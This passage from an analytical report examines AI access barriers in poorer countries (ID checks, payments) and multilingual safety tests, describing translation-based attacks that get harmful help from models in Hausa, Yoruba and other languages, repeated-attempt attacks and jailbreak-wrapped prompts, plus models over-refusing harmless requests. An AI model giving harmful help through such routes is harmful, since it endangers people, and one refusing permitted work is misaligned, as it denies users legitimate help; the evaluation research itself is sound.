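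These rates may be too low for an applicant in Lilongwe, because the sample had American documents and left out people who gave up before finishing all five checks. They may also be too high, because nobody told the participants whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again with a better photo. If a second attempt had an independent chance of success, Marmot's 10.5% would fall to about 1%, and a rate of 21.3% to about 4.5%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because a scratched card or a poor camera will often spoil the second photo too.

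The results are also of little use for judging Persona, which isn't on the GSA's list of suppliers for the study. The list named TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). The GSA planned to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections, which would be especially relevant in poorer countries.

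There appears to be no comparable public test of African or South Asian documents. The software has to recognise a card's layout, read its script and match the name to the one on the account. Regardless of the holder's face, a product could read a Texas driving licence perfectly and struggle with a Bangladeshi national ID.

In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, CHENCHAOHSUN described a similar problem and blamed a language mismatch in the software that reads text from the document. The reply was that OpenAI did not support retries and that support staff could not reset the check. Other complaints do not involve language. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a first-time applicant reported being rejected after the process had seemed to succeed. The developer who wanted o3 tried a passport,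 a driving licence and a national ID, and kept getting a message that the session had expired. Another user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the card. He said he hadn't known that OpenAI's rules forbid this, and he could not try again.

These posts show how a small mistake or a technical fault can become permanent. We can't infer from them how often that happens, because people who pass rarely post about it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its rejection rate by country, and no other AI company appears to do so. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a Nigerian with a valid passport fails more often than a German with one.

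### Paying from abroad

The World Bank found that 75% of adults in low- and middle-income economies had an account at a bank or with a mobile money provider in 2024, up from 42% in 2011. Ownership is lowest in the Middle East and North Africa, where 53% of adults outside the region's rich countries have an account, according to FinDev Gateway's *Financial Inclusion*.

Comparing account ownership with internet use gives a better idea of who could use AI but can't pay for it. In Lebanon, 94% of adults are online and 23% have an account. The share who are online without an account is therefore at least 71%, which assumes every account holder is online, and at most 77%, the share with no account. The last column below applies the same arithmetic to other countries.

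| Country | Adults online | Adults with an account | Adults online without an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 94% | 23% | 71–77% |
| Iraq | 76% | 30% | 46–70% |
| Cambodia | 81% | 39% | 42–61% |
| Pakistan | 36% | 27% | 9–36% |
| Niger | 16% | 15% | 1–16% |
| Nigeria | 38% | 63% | 0–37% |
| Malawi | 21% | 50% | 0–21% |
| India | 46% | 89% | 0–11% |
| Kenya | 60% | 90% | 0–10% |

By this measure, the payment barrier is widest in middle-income countries where most people are online but few have accounts. Lebanon's figure reflects a banking crisis that began in 2019, when banks stopped letting people withdraw their savings. Arabic, the main language of Lebanon and Iraq, is in Joshi and colleagues' top class for available text. People in Niger and Malawi are poorer, but fewer of them are online, so fewer face the payment barrier.

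An account isn't enough to pay OpenAI or Anthropic unless it comes with a card they accept. In Arab countries outside Africa, only 20% of adults use their account with a card or phone, according to the World Bank's *Data from the Global Findex 2025*. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 20% of adults have mobile money and no other account. In 19 African countries, including Malawi, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people with only mobile money outnumber those with a bank account. The table therefore understates how many people can't pay these companies, and Kenya's 90% in particular overstates how many could buy API credit directly.

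For some people, payment is the only obstacle. About 80 million adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have a phone, an ID and a SIM in their own name but no account of any kind. If their phones have cameras, they could in principle pass the identity check but would have no way to pay.

Even people with a bank card may be unable to pay a foreign company. In 2022 several Nigerian banks, short of dollars, cut foreign spending on naira cards to $20 a month, and some then stopped it. ChatGPT's first paid plan launched early the next year at $20 a month before tax. Banks began to restore foreign payments in 2025, with caps that a heavy API user could reach long before a casual subscriber.

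These limits come from currency shortages, so they are not a burden of AI safety. The rule about where a payment method comes from is a safety control, but it adds little to the problem in Nigeria. A Nigerian developer whose own card fails can ask a relative in Britain to pay, since OpenAI supports both countries. The rule has more effect on people in unsupported countries, who might otherwise have used a borrowed foreign card to get access.

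AI companies can reduce the payment barrier without weakening any check on misuse. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India, priced in rupees, and accepted payment through UPI, the country's instant bank-transfer system. Local payment firms can also help. Since 2022 M-PESA, Kenya's main mobile money service, has let users create a virtual Visa card for purchases abroad. But such cards may not work everywhere, as the Nigerian user with the Eversend card found.

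### What happened when banks checked identities

For decades, banks have asked customers for proof of identity, mainly to stop money laundering and, since 2001, terrorist financing. Their experience is the longest record of how such checks affect poorer people.

In the eight African countries with low ID coverage, a third of adults without ID told the World Bank that lacking it made financial services hard to use. In Uganda, about half did. Among people in Sub-Saharan Africa with no account, 15% said they had no mobile money because they lacked the documents. Worldwide, though, the most common reason people give for having no account is that they have too little money to need one. Poverty probably also keeps more people away from paid AI services than ID checks do.

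Rules that seem harmless in a rich country can exclude many people elsewhere. In the early 2000s, South Africa required banks to verify each customer's home address, although millions of people lived in informal settlements with no formal address. The government later exempted basic accounts from the rule. OpenAI accepts an operating address in place of a registered one, but a small firm whose market stall has no formal address could find even that difficult to provide.

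Banks have also dropped whole groups of customers when checking them individually seemed too costly or risky, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. The accounts earned Barclays little, and a single compliance failure could have brought a very large fine, so it had reason to close them even if it thought most of the families using these firms were not financing terrorism.

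An AI company could reason in the same way about a small market. If only a few hundred customers in a country would pay for an advanced model, it may not be worth learning to read that country's ID cards, and the company would lose little revenue by refusing them all. AI companies are under less pressure in one respect, because they have mostly chosen to identify their customers, while banks are legally obliged to. But a bank usually has a branch or a local agent who can look at a smudged card and ask a question, whereas someone in Lilongwe whose OpenAI check fails has no office to visit.

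Excluding people can also defeat the purpose of the checks, because people without bank accounts use cash and informal lenders, and investigators find those transactions harder to trace. This is one reason the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its standards in February 2025. The revision asks for measures "proportionate" to the risk and tells countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. For example, a farmer with a small savings account shouldn't need the same documents as a company that moves millions across borders.

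OpenAI's system is already proportionate in one sense, since developers who can't prove their identity keep access to the models they could use before. It is harder to judge whether the models behind the check are dangerous enough to justify it, because OpenAI doesn't say which ones they are. The Task Force can criticise a government whose banks shut out low-risk customers, but no international body has that role for AI companies. Each company therefore decides when to ask for ID and how to treat people who don't have it.

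## Do models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages?

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 gave harmful help with under 1% of the requests in English and nearly 80% when they tried several low-resource languages. The higher figure counts every request that worked in at least one of those languages, so the rate in any single language was lower. Soon afterwards Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026).

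OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4. Some newer models still help with harmful requests much more often in low-resource languages, while others rarely do so in any language. Researchers also disagree about how to count garbled answers, and the same model can look very safe or very dangerous depending on the method they choose.

### How MSafeTemp builds its requests

The broadest recent test uses MSafeTemp, the 60-language set of matched harmful and harmless requests that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026. It starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard English collection. An AI model turns each request into a template by removing the harmful phrase, and a second model checks that the template still makes sense. The first model then translates the template and writes two paraphrases, giving three templates per request in each language. It fills each template with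 up to five different harmful phrases, for up to 15 versions of each request per language.

Most languages also have a localised set, in which the harmful phrase refers to something from the region, such as an extremist group or a historical atrocity. The model takes these references from a "cultural card", an AI-written list of local groups, institutions and events.

Each model answered about 174,000 harmful requests built from the templates, and another AI model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged whether each answer gave harmful help.

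This process relies on AI models for almost everything, including translation. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to rate samples, and the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels and rated the wording 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. But the samples covered only Chinese and ten European languages, so no expert rated the Hausa, Yoruba or Zulu requests, where translation errors seem most likely.

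### What MSafeTemp found

The table gives attack success rates on the HarmBench requests, in percent. The English column uses the same templates as the translations. The last column averages the published rates for four African languages with little digital text.

| Model | English | All translated languages | Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
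| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3 | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2 | 13.7 | 15.4 |

Seven of the eight models gave harmful help more often in the four African languages than in English. The exception was Google's Gemma, where the difference was small. The gap between the African languages and English was half a percentage point for Qwen but 15 points for Olmo. GPT-OSS also had a small gap, but it refused many harmless requests as well.

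An average over all languages can hide a language gap, as Llama's results show. Its rate was 16.0% in Yoruba, but its average on the translated requests was 5.3%, partly because it did well in many European languages, with rates of 1.4% in French and 0.4% in Dutch. That average is also well below its 13.0% rate on the original English requests, but translation accounts for only about a third of the difference. Turning the requests into templates had already lowered the English rate to 8.0%.

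Apertus-v1.5-8B, a small model from a Swiss public research project, shows the clearest low-resource gap. It gave harmful help on 0.7% of requests in French and 0.1% in Chinese, compared with 8.4% in Swahili, 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba.

In other results, the amount of text available in a language was a poor guide to how reliably Olmo and Llama refused harmful requests. Olmo gave harmful help on 24.4% of requests in Greek and 21.9% in Hungarian, about the same as its 21.8% in Hausa. In Amharic, which has far less digital text than Greek, its rate was only 7.8%. Llama's rate in Japanese, which has abundant text, was 14.5%, nearly as high as in Yoruba.

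The English figures are somewhat uncertain because they rest on only 200 requests. Llama's 13.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 8.5% to 18.0%. Olmo's zero on the original requests doesn't mean that it never gives harmful help in English, since a model with a true rate of 1.5% would occasionally score zero on 200 requests. But Olmo's rate in translation has an interval of 12.2% to 15.2%, so chance cannot explain the gap between its English and translated results.

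Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test in 44 languages with 500 requests from another collection, WildGuardMix. Olmo again gave harmful help more often in translation, on 10.7% of requests compared with 2.8% in the original English. Its worst language was Swahili, at 19.1%. Llama's rate fell slightly in translation, from 6.7% to 5.6%, and Qwen's stayed at or below 0.3%. Gemma's rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, reversing the direction of its earlier result.

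Local references made surprisingly little difference on average. On HarmBench, five of the seven models in a paired comparison gave harmful help less often when the request named something local. The pattern looks different in Hausa, where Llama gave harmful help on 19.9% of localised requests, against 11.0% of ordinary translations. Gemma's rates were 10.2% and 5.8%, and Apertus-v1.5's were 38.6% and 11.1%. The localised and translated requests don't match exactly, because a local reference fitted only about a quarter of the templates. Still, the results suggest that translating an English test into Hausa could miss some of the worst failures, such as those involving groups that are familiar to Hausa speakers but would never appear in an English-language test.

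### The joint government test

Neuwinger and colleagues relied on an AI judge, so a test in which people read the answers is a useful check. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, which Singapore led with government-backed institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The test used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

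People then marked each answer as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. Across the languages, one model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and the other 73.7%. The results don't show which model got which score. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 points of their English results. Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give an attack success rate, because some of the prompts were harmless and an answer could fail by being irrelevant.

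The gap was therefore modest, and Mandarin and Japanese, which are not low-resource languages, also scored below English. On the attempts to override instructions, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in each of Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili). The testers examined 127 of these attempts in which the Korean and English answers differed in content. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29.

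On privacy, English scored lower than some other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 points for the other.

In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on some types of harm, so a Kenyan user's protection may depend more on which model a developer picked than on the language. The Kenyan team also reported problems that the scores don't capture. Some answers gave part of the forbidden information before explaining that it was illegal, and others repeated the question, answered a different one or switched to English.

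This exercise was small by the standards of MSafeTemp. Most languages had few annotators, the results came from a single run per language, and both models are now old. The exercise was mainly meant to work out how to run such tests, and the institutes describe the safety findings as indicative.

### When the model doesn't understand

Somali is the best example of how garbled answers affect the results. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Dahir, a native speaker, checked the translations. An AI judge sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear answers, which were mostly incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. None of the English answers was unclear.

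| Model | Refused in English | Harmful help in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 out of 400 in English to 97 in Somali, but responses giving harmful help rose only from 21 to 30. Aya, which had one of the largest falls in refusals, gave harmful help less often in Somali than in English.

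A Somali reader could use only some of the 30 harmful answers. Only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. Some of the others were mostly technical text or computer code, which could still be useful to an attacker because code doesn't depend on the language around it.

Dahir also sent each model 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and the other three models each answered 2% or less helpfully. So those three are close to useless in Somali, for both harmless and harmful purposes. Gemma, the most useful model for Somali speakers, also produced nearly all the fluent harmful text. A developer who improves a model's Somali without checking its refusals could therefore turn many of those unclear answers into harmful ones.

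Researchers disagree on how to count such answers. The multilingual benchmark *Minionese* (2026) counts an answer as a successful attack unless its classifier labels it a refusal. Under that rule, Dahir's labels would give Llama an attack success rate of 93% in Somali, compared with 12% if only harmful help is counted.

Tests can also overstate how reliably a model refuses. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that was recorded as refusing all 500 harmful Hausa requests before it had any safety tuning. An AI judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and often the model had failed to engage with the Hausa. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests.

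Azime and colleagues used a stricter rule for their African-language dataset. They rated an answer as low in safety if it avoided harm only because it was incoherent or off-topic, since the model had not detected the danger. This rule makes sense when the person asking is thinking about suicide and needs to be directed to help, but it is less suitable for estimating what an attacker could obtain, because garbled instructions are as useless to an attacker as a refusal.

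The main MSafeTemp results on HarmBench count garbled answers as harmless, so they may make models that handle a language poorly look safer than they are. On WildGuardMix, Neuwinger and colleagues removed garbled answers before calculating the rates, but the remaining answers are not a random sample. Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most of the Amharic requests, so its Amharic score reflects only the requests it could finish answering.

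### Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and Hausa

Anyanwu and colleagues avoided much of this confusion by having people score comprehension separately. They assembled 400 harmful English requests, more than half written for Nigerian circumstances, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language scored every answer from six models. Four of the models were open, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both designed to be fast and cheap.

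Refusal rates were as high as 69% in English and as low as 0% in Yoruba, which most models understood poorly. Despite this poor comprehension, attack success rates rose for most models in the two Nigerian languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent across languages, and GPT-4o Mini had the largest increase, at 23 percentage points in Yoruba. That increase is the best evidence here that a commercial model can be substantially easier to attack in a low-resource language, though GPT-4o Mini was never OpenAI's strongest model and is now outdated.

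Aya 101, an open model trained on 101 languages, had the highest attack success rate in English, at 60%, and understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. Training a model on a language evidently doesn't guarantee that it can understand that language, let alone reliably refuse harmful requests in it.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared Hausa with English in 1,440 responses from three models to adversarial prompts. Of all responses, 64.8% were unsafe. In 35 cases, a response that was safe in English became unsafe in Hausa, a "drift rate" of 13.5%. This rate doesn't measure the gap between the languages, because it leaves out responses that were unsafe in English but safe in Hausa. If there were about as many of those, the two languages would have had similar rates of unsafe responses.

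Other West African languages have received less attention. Anyanwu and colleagues note that an earlier study of refusals in the region, Faruna's LSR (2026), used a small dataset, tested only one model, and didn't check whether the model understood the requests. The Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 adversarial queries from experts in seven languages, including Igbo, but focused on gathering queries rather than testing models.

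None of these results comes from a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Qwen3.5-27B gives some grounds for optimism, because it is an open model of modest size and its highest rate in any MSafeTemp language was 1.2%, in Zulu. If Alibaba can achieve that, the leading American companies presumably can too. But size and general ability don't ensure it, since Llama-3.3-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen and did much worse. Without published results, a developer in Kano has no good way to tell whether a leading commercial model refuses as reliably in Hausa as in English.

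### Errors in translation and judging

Translation can distort a comparison of refusal rates across languages even when the model understands each language. If the translation drops the harmful part of a request, a helpful answer is no longer a failure, but an automated judge that relies on the original label may still count it as a failure. Legal differences can have a similar effect. Vij and colleagues found that a copyright request was no longer clearly a request for wrongdoing in places where the copyright had expired.

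Translated requests can also differ from what real users write. The Farsi prompts in the joint test were formal and sometimes mixed in English, while people often write to chatbots informally. The Canadian institute that handled Farsi warned that requests originally written in Farsi might give different results. This mismatch could be an even bigger problem in Nigeria, where many people switch between English and a local language in the same sentence.

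Automated judges add errors of their own. In the joint test, the AI judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of the labels in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Kiswahili was not among the six, so judging errors don't simply increase as a language becomes rarer online.

The most common disagreement involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted these, which makes a model look safer than it is. It also overlooked refusals that came later in an answer in Farsi, and at least one in Kiswahili that opened with "Sorry, I can't". Missed refusals make a model look more dangerous in any study that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack.

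Judging errors can be as large as the differences between languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested how well models withstand persuasion in Indian languages. The attack success rate for one model, Sarvam-M, ranged from 67.3% in Punjabi to 74.7% in Bengali. When people checked 100 responses per language from a mix of models, the success rates they found differed from the AI judge's by 5 to 9 percentage points, so these results don't reliably show that Sarvam-M is safer in Punjabi.

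The large gaps in MSafeTemp are harder to dismiss. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other AI models re-judge a sample of 5,000 responses from smaller models. The new judges agreed only moderately with the original on what counted as harmful, mostly because the original was stricter about partial or ambiguous help. The original judge had found more harmful help in translation in three cases, and one new judge found the same in all three, the other in two. Using a different judge would therefore change the exact rates but probably not the direction of a large gap.

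Dahir used a version of Claude as the judge. Its own safety controls blocked it from classifying 34 of the 800 responses, so he labelled those by hand.

### Who is harmed?

The share of the harm that falls on speakers of the language depends on the request. In the Yoruba and Pidgin study, models were weakest at refusing requests involving stereotypes and discrimination against Nigerian ethnic, regional, religious or gender groups, and attacks of this kind in Pidgin succeeded 44% of the time. Abuse written in fluent Pidgin is likely to do most of its damage in Nigeria, where people can read it and know the groups involved.

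Malicious code, by contrast, does the same damage whatever the language of the request, so an attacker who can choose the language will care about the model's weakest language rather than its average across languages. An English-only test of Apertus-v1.5 would suggest a risk of 0.3%, but for an attacker who can switch languages the risk is at least 15.5%, the rate in Yoruba.

Repeated attempts raise the risk further. Neuwinger and colleagues tested 200 HarmBench requests across all the languages and wordings, with roughly 870 attempts per request, and counted how many got harmful help at least once. All 200 did with Olmo and Llama, compared with 74.5% with GPT-OSS and 42.5% with Qwen, even though GPT-OSS and Qwen each gave harmful help on only about one attempt in 250. These results are the closest recent equivalent to the 80% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with far fewer attempts.

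A company that runs its own model can notice hundreds of similar requests and block the account, as OpenAI does for repeated high-risk requests about biology and chemistry. Nobody can do that once an attacker has downloaded the model. All eight models in the MSafeTemp table can be downloaded, so anyone with a suitable computer, in Nigeria or elsewhere, can exploit a weakness in how they refuse requests in Hausa or Yoruba.

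## Are harmless requests refused more often in low-resource languages?

Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Hausa face a "Dual Curse". Under the "Harmfulness Curse", they get more dangerous output than English speakers do. Under the "Relevance Curse", they also get less useful help, partly because models refuse their legitimate questions.

One explanation is that developers calibrate safety controls on English. A model can then both miss slurs in a local language and mistake harmless local terms for threats. For example, it might treat a question about religious practice in a Muslim-majority country as extremism, or a discussion of colonial violence as hate speech.

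The first half of the Dual Curse has good support for some models, including Olmo and Apertus-v1.5. The second half has much less support, and most of the available data suggests the opposite.

### What the second curse rests on

In Shen and colleagues' 2024 tests, models followed instructions almost perfectly in English but only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues use this drop of 20 percentage points as their main figure for the Relevance Curse. It measures whether answers address the request, not how often models refuse. A model that answered a question about maize with a paragraph about rice would lower the score even if no safety control were involved. The requests in the tests were also malicious, so the result can't show how often models refuse harmless ones.

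Lucas and colleagues say that GPT-5 refuses to write ethnic slurs and anti-Chinese conspiracy theories in English but generates them in Javanese, which has 83 million speakers. They add that it declines to help a Javanese-speaking student who asks about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, but gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer to the same question. They also credit this to Shen and colleagues, whose paper came out more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Lucas and colleagues later tell the same story about GPT-4, so "GPT-5" is probably a mistake. Whichever model it was, one refused question can't show how common such refusals are.

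The other studies cited on this point mostly concern English. Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave worse answers to people writing in African American or Indian English, and hate-speech classifiers wrongly flagged posts by African Americans. These findings make it plausible that AI systems serve people badly when they write in ways the developers didn't expect, but they don't measure how often chatbots refuse harmless questions in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

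The evidence is thin partly because few people have studied the question. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 safety studies and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They acknowledge that several of their key figures need independent replication, and they propose a better measure, the false refusal rate. Testers would send matched requests in 20 to 25 languages, from the best-resourced to the least, and count refusals of requests that the community itself considers legitimate, and fluent speakers would check the results. Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, but MSafeTemp is fairly close.

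### Harmless twins in 60 languages

MSafeTemp pairs each harmful request with harmless ones built on the same sentence. In a made-up example, a request for help getting a banned weapon through customs might become one for getting a guitar through customs. Neuwinger and colleagues count a refusal as an error only when a full answer would be safe. They exclude borderline requests, where a good answer would withhold some details, because refusing those isn't clearly wrong.

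This table gives the percentage of harmless HarmBench requests that each model refused, averaged from the published rates for each group of languages. If refusals rose as digital text became scarcer, the last column would have the highest numbers. The four African languages are the same as in the earlier table of harmful help.

| Model | English | Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish | Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu |
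|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3 | 36.6 | 24.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 33.0 | 32.3 | 3.4 |
| Apertus-8B | 20.9 | 14.2 | 0.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 15.2 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.7 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

Seven of the eight models refused harmless requests less often in the African languages than in English. The difference was large for some models. Apertus-v1.5, for example, refused one in three harmless requests in English and about one in thirty in the African languages. Llama was the exception, but its refusal rate was low in both English and the African languages.

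GPT-OSS, Apertus-v1.5 and Qwen also had high refusal rates in the six other well-resourced languages, similar to their rates in English. The drop in refusals also appears outside Africa. Apertus-v1.5 refused only 5.1% of harmless requests in Basque, 6.5% in Maltese and 7.1% in Welsh. Smaller languages closely related to a larger one may be an exception, as the same model refused 32.9% in Belarusian, almost exactly its rate in Russian.

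Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests had no obvious relationship to how well-resourced the language was. It refused 27.8% of these requests in Dutch, 19.8% in Estonian and 15.8% in Swedish, but only 0.3% in Yoruba and none in Amharic.

Several models refuse fewer harmless requests in the languages where they give harmful help more often. Olmo gave harmful help on 0.2% of requests in English and refused 11.7% of the harmless ones, while in Hausa the rates were 21.8% and 1.0%. Llama gave harmful help on 0.4% of requests in Dutch, where it refused many harmless ones, and on 16.0% in Yoruba. Under the Dual Curse, both rates should be worse in Hausa and Yoruba. Instead, these models behave as if their threshold for refusing were higher in those languages, so they refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

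### Requests that look like jailbreaks

Results from the second collection, WildGuardMix, are less favorable to critics of the Relevance Curse. Nearly all of its source requests are adversarial, often long role-plays written to get past a model's refusals. The harmless versions keep the suspicious framing, and models refuse more of them. Across all languages, GPT-OSS refused 45.1%, compared with 31.8% on HarmBench, and Qwen refused 17.0%, compared with 3.5%.

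This collection has no Hausa or Zulu, so the last column of the next table averages three African languages.

| Model | English | Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish | Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 44.0 | 31.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.6 | 45.6 | 35.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 41.4 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 32.3 | 12.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.6 | 15.2 | 20.9 |
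| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Seven models again refused less in the African languages than in English, but Qwen refused more. Its refusal rate was highest in Yoruba, at 25.8%, and it refused more often than in English in 37 of the other 43 languages. It also gave harmful help more often in Yoruba (0.7%) than in English (0.3%). Qwen therefore shows both parts of the Dual Curse in Yoruba, although the difference in harmful help is tiny.

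Qwen matters more than most of the other models here because it combined low attack success with few refusals on HarmBench, which is what developers want. If better models come to resemble Qwen, false refusals could become the more common problem for Yoruba speakers. But the result depends heavily on the kind of request. On HarmBench, Qwen refused fewer harmless requests in Yoruba (2.0%) than in English (4.3%). Its refusal rate in Chinese was also the highest of any language tested on HarmBench but the lowest on WildGuardMix.

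Averages also hide differences between African languages. GPT-OSS refused 50.5% of the harmless WildGuardMix requests in Swahili, tied with Lithuanian for its highest rate, and 25.5% in Amharic, its lowest. Gemma's highest rate was also in Swahili, but at 13.6% it was barely above the 13.0% in English. Apertus-70B's 10.5% average comes mostly from Yoruba, in which it refused 23.1% of the harmless requests but none of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Its rates for individual languages are less reliable than most, because many of its WildGuardMix answers were garbled and went unscored.

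GPT-OSS used up its whole output limit on reasoning for about 24% of the harmless WildGuardMix requests and never produced an answer that could be scored. Its figures leave these failures out. Including them, it either refused or gave no answer to roughly 58% of the harmless requests.

Suspicious framing can affect refusals more than language does. When Neuwinger and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in known jailbreak texts, Qwen refused 31.1% of them, nine times its rate on the plain HarmBench versions. A farmer asking when to plant millet wouldn't include jailbreak text, so the plain HarmBench rates are probably closer to what she would experience. Even those may be too high, because each harmless request has the sentence structure of a harmful one.

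### How harmless are the "harmless" requests?

If some of the requests labelled harmless in a test are actually harmful, sensible refusals are counted as over-refusals. Safety experts who checked samples of MSafeTemp for Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, rejected 19%, were unsure about 12% and skipped the rest. Some raters thought that a fictional or toned-down version of a harmful request could still do harm.

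If all of the 19% were actually harmful and GPT-OSS refused every one, 12.8 points of its 31.8% refusal rate on HarmBench would be mistakes, spread over the 81% of requests that were harmless. Its over-refusal rate would then be about 16%, which is half the published figure but still several times Qwen's 3.5%. If the requests that raters were unsure about or skipped were also harmful, nearly all of GPT-OSS's refusals could in principle have been justified.

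Labelling errors distort the comparison between languages only if they are more common in some languages than in others, which they may be. In English and German, the raters endorsed at least 78 of 80 harmless labels. In the other nine languages, they endorsed at most 118 of 220, or about 54%. Some of this gap could come from stricter raters, since most languages had only one. But if the labels are less accurate outside English, the test overstates over-refusal more for translated requests than for English ones. Correcting for that would further weaken the case for the Relevance Curse. No rater read any of the African-language requests, so the size of the error there is unknown.

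The sets of harmless requests also differ between languages. An AI judge removed candidates that were still unsafe or no longer made sense, and more remained in some languages than in others. On WildGuardMix, the harmless requests had 12,062 filled slots in English and 5,540 in Yoruba. If the remaining Yoruba requests happened to be blander, models would refuse fewer of them for reasons unrelated to Yoruba.

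Other over-refusal tests have similar weaknesses. OR-Bench, a widely used English collection, consists of requests that look harmful but are supposed to be safe, yet Neuwinger and colleagues' AI judge classified about 20% of them as harmful. The choice of test can affect refusal rates far more than the choice of language. Apertus-8B, for example, refused 82.6% of the OR-Bench requests but only about 10% of the harmless HarmBench requests across 60 languages. LinguaSafe, another multilingual benchmark, also measures oversensitivity, but it doesn't pair harmful and harmless versions of the same sentence. MORBench leaves out low-resource languages.

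Judging errors are less of a concern here than they were for help with harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues had a second AI model re-judge a sample of answers to harmless requests, and its judgments closely matched the first model's.

A bigger problem is that the over-refusal rate doesn't account for garbled answers. Apertus-v1.5 refused none of the harmless requests in Hausa, but that could mean it helped every user or gave many of them nonsense.

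### When a failed answer passes for a safe one

Researchers can tell these cases apart with AfriGuard, which Azime and colleagues released in October 2026. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with an English version of every request. It starts from roughly 500 scenarios per language, which the AI model Grok 3 wrote in English about the country where the language is spoken. Three people from that country checked whether each scenario was plausible and true to local life. They approved almost all of the scenarios for nine of the languages and about 85% for Wolof.

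Grok then wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. One Swahili scenario concerns fraudsters who pose as aid agencies helping refugees in Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. A safe request asks how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. This pairing is looser than MSafeTemp's because the two requests share a setting but are worded differently. But a person in Goma might well make the safe request.

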